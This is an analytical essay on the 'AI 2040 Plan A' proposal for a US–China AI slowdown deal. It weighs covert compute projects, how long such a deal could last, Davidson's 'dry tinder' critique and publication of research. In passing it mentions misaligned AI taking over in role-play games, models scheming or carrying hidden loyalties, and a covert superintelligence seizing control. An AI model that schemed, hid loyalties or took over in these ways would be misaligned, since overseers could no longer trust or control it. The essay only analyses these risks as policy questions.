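In 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders continue to make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them for a leader who is attempting a coup. The boundary between policy and sovereignty could be hard to draw, because an AI that can refuse an illegitimate order has to decide which orders are legitimate. After a disputed election, that could mean deciding who governs. Soon after the handover, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

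### What the estimates rest on

The authors estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A simple calculation shows where a figure like that could come from. They think such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal. They also estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So:

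time the covert project needs = 5^(log₁₀ 30) × time the leading company would have needed

The covert project would need about 11 times as long as a leading company to complete an intelligence explosion. That is about eleven years if the company could have done it in one year, but less than three years if the company could have done it in three months. The estimate depends on how fast an explosion would be, which nobody knows, and on how much the covert project learns from everyone else.

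"AI 2040 Plan A" puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and wins at less than 10%, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain by signing and cheating whatever the odds, since the deal would slow America either way. This is a better reason to sign than to cheat, because if inspectors discovered a covert project, the American slowdown that China wanted could end.

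The broader estimates are personal judgements. AI 2040 Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. Together these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that something like the plan happens and avoids total catastrophe.

The 15% estimate looks low given that the team, in reply to a critic, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks that in a race people would more likely than not lose control of AI. If every failed deal led back to a race like today's, the chance of catastrophe would be above 25%. A weakened deal might still slow AI development, and the team may have assumed that the deal mostly holds when it estimated 15%. A single figure for the risk of attempting the plan should probably be higher.

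The team has also run about 100 role-playing exercises. About ten began with the United States and China already inclined towards Plan A, and those went better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments limited compute without checking what companies did with it. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

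Ten games are far too few to support a figure of 15%, especially when a player may decide whether the AIs turn out to be aligned. But the games show how a slowdown could last for years and achieve very little.

### Why not wait longer?

Alexander argues that the slowdown should last a decade or two because deals collapse, covert projects catch up, technology improves, and other dangers accumulate.

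His examples of failed deals are START and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He could also have mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted 56 years, but Plan A requires far more of its members than that treaty does. If the deal has a 50% chance of failing by 2040, as AI 2040 Plan A estimates, its yearly risk of failure is about 6%. At that rate, it would have about a 15% chance of lasting thirty years and less than one chance in a hundred million of lasting three centuries.

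A defender of longer plans would point out that the risk could fall once the deal had survived its early years. Kokotajlo says that if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades, he would have a strong reason to favour something much closer to a full shutdown. So the case for a ten-year plan depends heavily on pessimism about diplomacy.

Covert projects impose a less rigid deadline than "more than a decade" suggests. AI 2040 Plan A predicts that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring tools would justify high confidence that no covert project existed. If that is right, the danger would shrink as the deal got older. One participant in the launch discussion also thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them. The risk of covert projects is a reason to finish quickly in the 2030s, but it has little bearing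 on whether to wait another fifty years if inspectors have ruled out such projects by then.

Improving technology is a stronger reason against delaying for centuries. Alexander fears ordinary academic hardware will eventually be enough to train dangerous AI, and then nobody could verify any deal. Another participant doubts that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than half. Even at half today's pace, the compute needed for a given ability would fall a hundredfold in about eight years. Alexander thinks stopping this progress entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

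Even if the deal holds, other dangers limit how long the slowdown should last. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling fertility and worsening politics. He isn't very worried about them over five years, but the longer people wait, the more these risks grow and the less further alignment work helps. He thinks these dangers alone would allow a slightly longer slowdown than the other considerations would.

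Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI lets us check this. Suppose people could go ahead now with Plan A's 15% risk of catastrophe. Waiting another century would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk to about 6% or less. Waiting another three centuries would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely, because humanity would have only a 74% chance of surviving the wait, compared with an 85% chance if it went ahead now.

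These results assume that the other dangers stay constant. A supporter of a much longer halt expects them to shrink, and compares the coming century with the one since 1926, in which France and Germany went from enemies to friends. If the great powers of 2126 got on that well, building superintelligence would be safer. But Europe fought the Second World War during that century, so the comparison supports waiting only if the world could survive a war like that.

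Together, Alexander's reasons make a good case against a delay of centuries that people have to enforce themselves, but they are much less precise about the difference between ten years and forty. His conclusion is "decades and not centuries".

### The exception for a delay that AI guards

Alexander would accept a much longer wait between the handover and the intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the explosion begins in 2040, soon after the handover, but he says this is just for narrative flow. If the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would wait. He thinks people would probably have conquered ageing by then, so the wait would lead to far fewer deaths.

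He makes this exception because he blames broken deals, cheating and nuclear war on people, and an aligned AI could prevent them. The idea of an AI guardian rests on the same hope. So his objection to long transitions is mostly to having people protect them.

It also means the plan has no good way to handle failure at its most important step. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. But without aligned AI to guard it, the pause would still face every problem that made Alexander reject a long delay, and the world would contain far more compute than in 2030.

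### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who wrote about the risk of AI-enabled coups, focuses his critique on this extra compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Companies build enormous data centres that the deal bars them from using for an intelligence explosion, but they can use them for one if the deal collapses.

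By his reading of the project's figures, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the same rule as before, in which ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast:

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion compared with 2030 | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
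| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Such speeds would make the pause less stable. A country that feared its rival might gain superintelligence within a week would be tempted to start first. The problem would be worse because companies would have published methods that regulators had banned, and anyone who cheated could adopt them all at once.

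How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. As Davidson says, if a fast explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't do much more harm. But if limited compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a new danger.

In the scenario, America and China enforce their deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending permission. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy the new data centres and return both to roughly the compute they had before.

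Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the cheat's data centres within days, and he doubts even more that it would choose to. If America cheated, China might leave America's data centres alone because America would destroy China's in return. The threat of retaliation, which discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, would then protect the cheat. Attacking would also weaken China's position relative to America's. In the scenario's 2040, China has a little over half as much compute as America, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides fell back on their stored older chips.

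To stop a rival that cheated from rebuilding, a country would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own. By 2040 these losses would amount to most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb a cheating country's data centres without waiting for human approval. That might make the threat believable, but it would let AI make a decision about war, perhaps before people had solved alignment.

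He leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If that deal failed, anyone who wanted a much faster explosion would have to build the hardware first, which takes time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers to expand compute, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because existing alignment methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Spare compute could also allow safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in words people can read.

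Davidson argues for starting with algorithms because governments could add hardware later but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. This overlooks part of Kokotajlo's point, which is that a government can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget a discovery. Neither man claims to know which approach is safer.

### Ambiguous evidence

A deal can also fail while everyone follows the rules. Kokotajlo's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous. In his example, a new president is enthusiastic about AI, alignment research has made some real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to destroy the world's data centres. America goes ahead, and everyone hopes the companies are right.

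Everyone in this scenario has a reason to believe the good news. The companies want to sell a better product, the president wants growth, and foreign governments want to avoid ruining their own economies. Fidelity to the deal's purpose could fail without anyone deciding to abandon it.

One critic in the launch discussion imagines a more ordinary failure. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training method, and its model then seems slightly smarter, though not on the usual tests. The American regulator has 200 employees and is also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Then a study suggests that the new models may be more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether one worrying score justifies an international crisis.

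*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that the plan contains only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what companies were doing, but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Kokotajlo expects ordinary diplomacy to settle most disputes, with tariffs and other pressure for moderate risks and the destruction of compute only for extreme ones. This might work when the two governments agree about how dangerous something is, but they most need a procedure when they disagree.

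His main reply is that anyone who builds superintelligence has to rely on someone's judgement, and that Plan A gives regulators more time and information than they would have in a race. He says that people who are very afraid of such mistakes should choose a shutdown. That is fair, but he is conceding that a slower pace doesn't solve the problem of judging the evidence.

### Publishing the research

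Plan A proposes that companies publish the records of their training data centres so that outsiders can help judge the plan. The records would include the design of each model, the training methods and the alignment techniques, but customers' conversations would stay private. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

Scientists could then check safety claims and look for hidden loyalties, and a rival company would have a strong reason to point out a danger that the developer had played down. Kokotajlo argued for this more strongly than his co-authors, some of whom thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He also thinks this is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

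Publication would help covert projects too. One critic wants governments to let only vetted researchers learn about advanced methods, since someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence. Another participant objected that if only American and Chinese officials knew of such an algorithm, either government could use it in secret.

Compulsory publication might also slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. Plan A treats this as an advantage, since it aims for most progress to come from compute. But researchers like to publish, and the freedom to do so might attract more of them. According to someone who was on a podcast with him, co-author Romeo Dean agreed that the slowdown in algorithmic progress "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side".

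Openness conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible. Governments could stop requiring publication if it proved dangerous, but they couldn't take back what companies had already published. Publication may still be worth the risk, because secrecy would make hidden loyalties and false safety claims much harder to find.

### Dismantling the chip supply

Another participant asks why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't dismantle the chip industry instead. They could destroy many of the existing AI chips, the advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the people who know how to build them. He thinks that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take ten to twenty years. Governments could use those years to revive the agreement.

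A long rebuilding time would change the estimates of how long an agreement could last, which have so far treated every collapse as final. Suppose an agreement has a 1% yearly risk of collapse, but governments revive it in time after 80% of collapses. The yearly risk of a final failure is then 0.2%, and the chance of lasting three centuries rises from 5% to 55%. The 80% is only an illustration, but a long rebuilding time is one of the few proposals that would make a very long delay noticeably more plausible.

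One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A's world because everyone there has advanced AI, could matter a lot in a world that had given up advanced AI. He imagined negotiations dragging on into 2040 while such a project came within a few years of automating AI research.

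The critic thought that spies had a more than 70% chance of discovering a project of that size and that other countries would bomb it. He also thought a covert superintelligence would find it harder to take over a world without large data centres and robot armies. But that protection would weaken if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

Winning support for dismantling would also be much harder. The critic expects Plan A's announcement to cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one that would follow dismantling. Plan A at least promises people rapid growth afterwards, which dismantling would require them to give up, perhaps for the rest of their lives.

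### Many builders, two governments

Unlike most proposals for a guided transition, Plan A would have many companies in many countries reach similar levels of AI, rather than have a small group build it, so that no president or chief executive controls all the best systems. Kokotajlo is frustrated by readers who think he proposes a global regulator. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

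A small group would still set the pace, because the American and Chinese governments would decide when to raise the ceiling. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The plan spreads access to AI much more widely than control over its pace.

Spreading AI also makes exclusion harder. Davidson notes that more companies and countries would gain the means to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s. Destroying compute also becomes more complicated. If China could reach some European data centres that the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European violation, and China and Europe might cheat together.

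The two leading governments would also have to agree on how powerful each should be. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection doesn't settle this, because both sides could verify the terms perfectly and still find them unacceptable.

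Kokotajlo points out that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario. Davidson worries more about what happens if the deal fails, because China would by then have nearly caught up and could use its industrial strength to win the race that followed. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.
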